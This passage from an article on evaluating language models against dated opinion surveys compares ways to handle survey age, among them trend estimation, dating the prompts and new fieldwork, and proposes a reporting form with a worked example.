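2. A language model, Alpaca-7B, turns the wording of the question into a list of 50 numbers. Training leaves Alpaca itself unchanged.
3. The system learns another 50 numbers for each respondent and 50 for each survey year, so that people with similar patterns of opinion end up with similar numbers.
4. A smaller network combines the three lists and predicts the probability that this person would agree with this statement in this year.
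5. The researchers average the predictions using survey weights and correct for a known bias in such averages.

To test the method, they hid the results for about a tenth of the combinations of question and year and had the system estimate them. The estimate was within five percentage points of the real result in 73.6% of cases. The average error was 3.4 points for years between two surveys, 4.6 for years before the first and 4.9 for years after the last.

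Updating an old survey means estimating opinion after the last survey, where the method is weakest. An average error of 4.9 points is slightly larger than the average shift on the ten repeated Pew questions, so the correction could easily add as much error as it removes on a typical question. It is more useful where there is good reason to think opinion has moved by ten points or more.

The method was much less accurate on questions that had never been in the survey. Only 17.5% of those estimates were within five points, and 34.3% were within ten.

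A simple trend line is often as good as Kim and Lee's method. They compared the method with four kinds of trend line, and the table shows the average errors in percentage points.

| Situation | Kim and Lee's method | Best trend line |
|---|---|---|
| One other survey of the question | 5.1 | Not possible |
| Two other surveys | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Nearest survey at least three years away | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Fast-changing questions | 4.5 | 4.4 |
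| All the questions each could handle | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The method is clearly worth its extra complexity when a question has only one or two past surveys. When there are more, fitting a straight line to their results works almost as well.

The word "forecasting" in the paper can also obscure a limit of the system. It predicts how particular respondents would have answered a question, using their replies to other questions in the same year. It can therefore fill in questions that a recent survey left out, but to estimate opinion in 2026 on a question last asked in 2018, it would still need people who took the survey in 2026.

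Any trend can fail when events intervene. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in scientists rose from 35% in January 2019 to 39% in November 2020. A straight line through those results gives about 41% for December 2021, but the real figure was 29%. The trend missed by 12 points, while reusing the 2019 figure would have missed by six. Kim and Lee's system has numbers for each year that could capture such events, but it hardly relies on them. Scrambling them reduced its accuracy at predicting individual answers only from 0.857 to 0.849, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

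It is circular to judge one language model using estimates made with another. Both models may have learned from much the same text, and if that text misrepresents some opinion, they can agree and both be wrong. The evaluator would then record the shared error as good alignment. Kim and Lee's training on real answers reduces this risk for questions the survey has asked before, but estimates for questions it has never asked depend heavily on what Alpaca learned from text.

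The estimates have other weaknesses as a reference distribution. They understate disagreement within most demographic groups, so a model that does the same would score better than it should. They are less accurate for racial minorities and for people with less education or income, which makes them a poor basis for testing how well a model represents those people. And because they have only two categories, they can't show a shift from "a great deal" to "a fair amount".

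Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Matching-LLM*, tried a more direct correction by taking a weighted average of old human answers and new model answers. They matched each American and Chinese respondent in wave 7 of the World Values Survey with a similar person from wave 6, and had GPT-4o answer as the wave 7 respondent. They set the weights using 14 questions. The old answers received 23% of the weight in the United States and 31% in China.

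On six more questions in each country, the mixture was closer to the real wave 7 average than GPT-4o alone in 11 of 12 cases. But on all six Chinese questions, the old answers alone were even closer, so the correction made the reference data for China worse. Jiang and colleagues warn that matching people by demographics "cannot make an old response contemporaneous". They also needed real wave 7 answers to set the weights, and an evaluator who had current answers to similar questions would need the correction less.

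Trend estimates are best kept out of the main score. An evaluator can use them to show how much the result might change, and should label them as estimates.

### Ask about the survey's own year

An evaluator can name the year of fieldwork in the prompt and ask the model to predict opinion at that time, so the old answers need no correction.

For some of its datasets, SimBench includes the date of the survey in the prompt. Its prompts describe the model as a group of people with certain characteristics and have it estimate what percentage of the group would choose each answer. They also give the survey year for Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro, the European Social Survey and two other collections, and a timeframe for the International Social Survey Programme.

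The prompts for OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA don't specify a year. For OpinionQA, the standard description says only that the group is from the United States, so a model can score lower for accurately predicting current opinion. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed datasets can't test how well models simulate changing opinions, but they could still have dated the OpinionQA prompts, because Santurkar and colleagues published the field dates. Dating the GlobalOpinionQA prompts would be harder, since its Pew questions aren't labeled with a year.

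Telling the model the survey year is easy, but models often make little use of it. Evaluators can test for this by giving a deliberately wrong year. If the evaluator says that it is 2025 and the model's predictions still fit the 2019 survey as well as they did with the correct year, even on questions where opinion changed, the model is probably ignoring the date.

Stating the survey year in the prompt is useful only for testing how well a model predicts survey answers. It can't show which answers the model gives by default, and a model could describe the public of 2019 perfectly and still give one-sided answers in ordinary conversation.

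### Commission new fieldwork

Researchers can ask people the original questions again in a new survey at the target date. If the evaluator records the model's answers before fieldwork begins, as the Baltimore researchers did, the survey results can't have been in the model's training data. The evaluator should turn off web search when collecting the answers, and record the exact model version, the prompts, the raw outputs and the planned analysis. This record also preserves the answers in case the developer later withdraws the model.

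The new survey should copy the old one's wording, answer options, interview mode and recruitment, so that a change in method isn't mistaken for a change in opinion. Volunteers from a cheap online panel, for example, are a poor match for Pew's randomly recruited panelists.

A very large sample is rarely worth the money if the aim is to measure how far opinion has moved, because the old survey's sampling error remains. Pew's 2017 gun survey was about as precise as a random sample of 1,200 people. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a new random sample of 1,000 would measure the change since 2017 to within about 4.2 percentage points. A sample of 5,000 would reduce that to 3.2 points, and no sample size could bring it below 2.8. Most evaluators would do better to interview fewer people and spend the savings on repeating more questions, starting with subjects on which major events have occurred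 since the original poll.

Running a new survey makes most sense for questions that Pew asked Americans and has not repeated. For an international comparison, each country adds to the cost, so waiting for wave 8 of the World Values Survey may be the only realistic choice.

### A reporting form

Whichever remedy an evaluator chooses, readers need enough information to judge how much the survey's age could matter. The form below gives them that information in six entries, filled in for Suh and colleagues' test of Llama-3-70B on OpinionQA before they trained the model on SubPOP. The question counts Suh and colleagues list add up to 494.

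| Entry | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Field dates per question | 14 Pew polls, from 4–18 April 2017 (44 questions) to 8–18 July 2021 (23 questions); a full list should accompany the form |
| Model dates | Training cutoff December 2023; released April 2024; date of test not stated |
| Target date | 31 December 2023, the end of the training data |
| Median gap | 4.9 years, with a range of 2.5 to 6.7 |
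| Estimated shift | 0.041, the average for ten repeated Pew questions |
| Score with range | Alignment 0.862 against the original answers; 0.821 to 0.903 at the target date |

The median question comes from the poll on race, whose fieldwork ended on 5 February 2019. The score is one minus the reported distance of 0.138, and the range is that score plus or minus the estimated shift. This assumes that Suh and colleagues divided their distances by the length of the answer scale, as OpinionQA does. Their formula omits this division, but without it an even split would be much further than 0.178 from the human answers.

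The range is only a rough guide. The ten repeated questions measure national opinion, while the score is an average over 22 groups. The questions also come from five polls and may not all be among the 494. A firm range would need repeated questions from that set, with a separate shift for each group. Still, even a rough range shows that there is little support for strong claims, since the model was only 0.040 closer to the human answers than an even split was, about the same as the estimated shift.

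If no later survey has repeated any of the questions, the evaluator should write "unknown" for the shift, because readers are likely to interpret a blank as a shift of zero. The evaluator should also give the score without a range.
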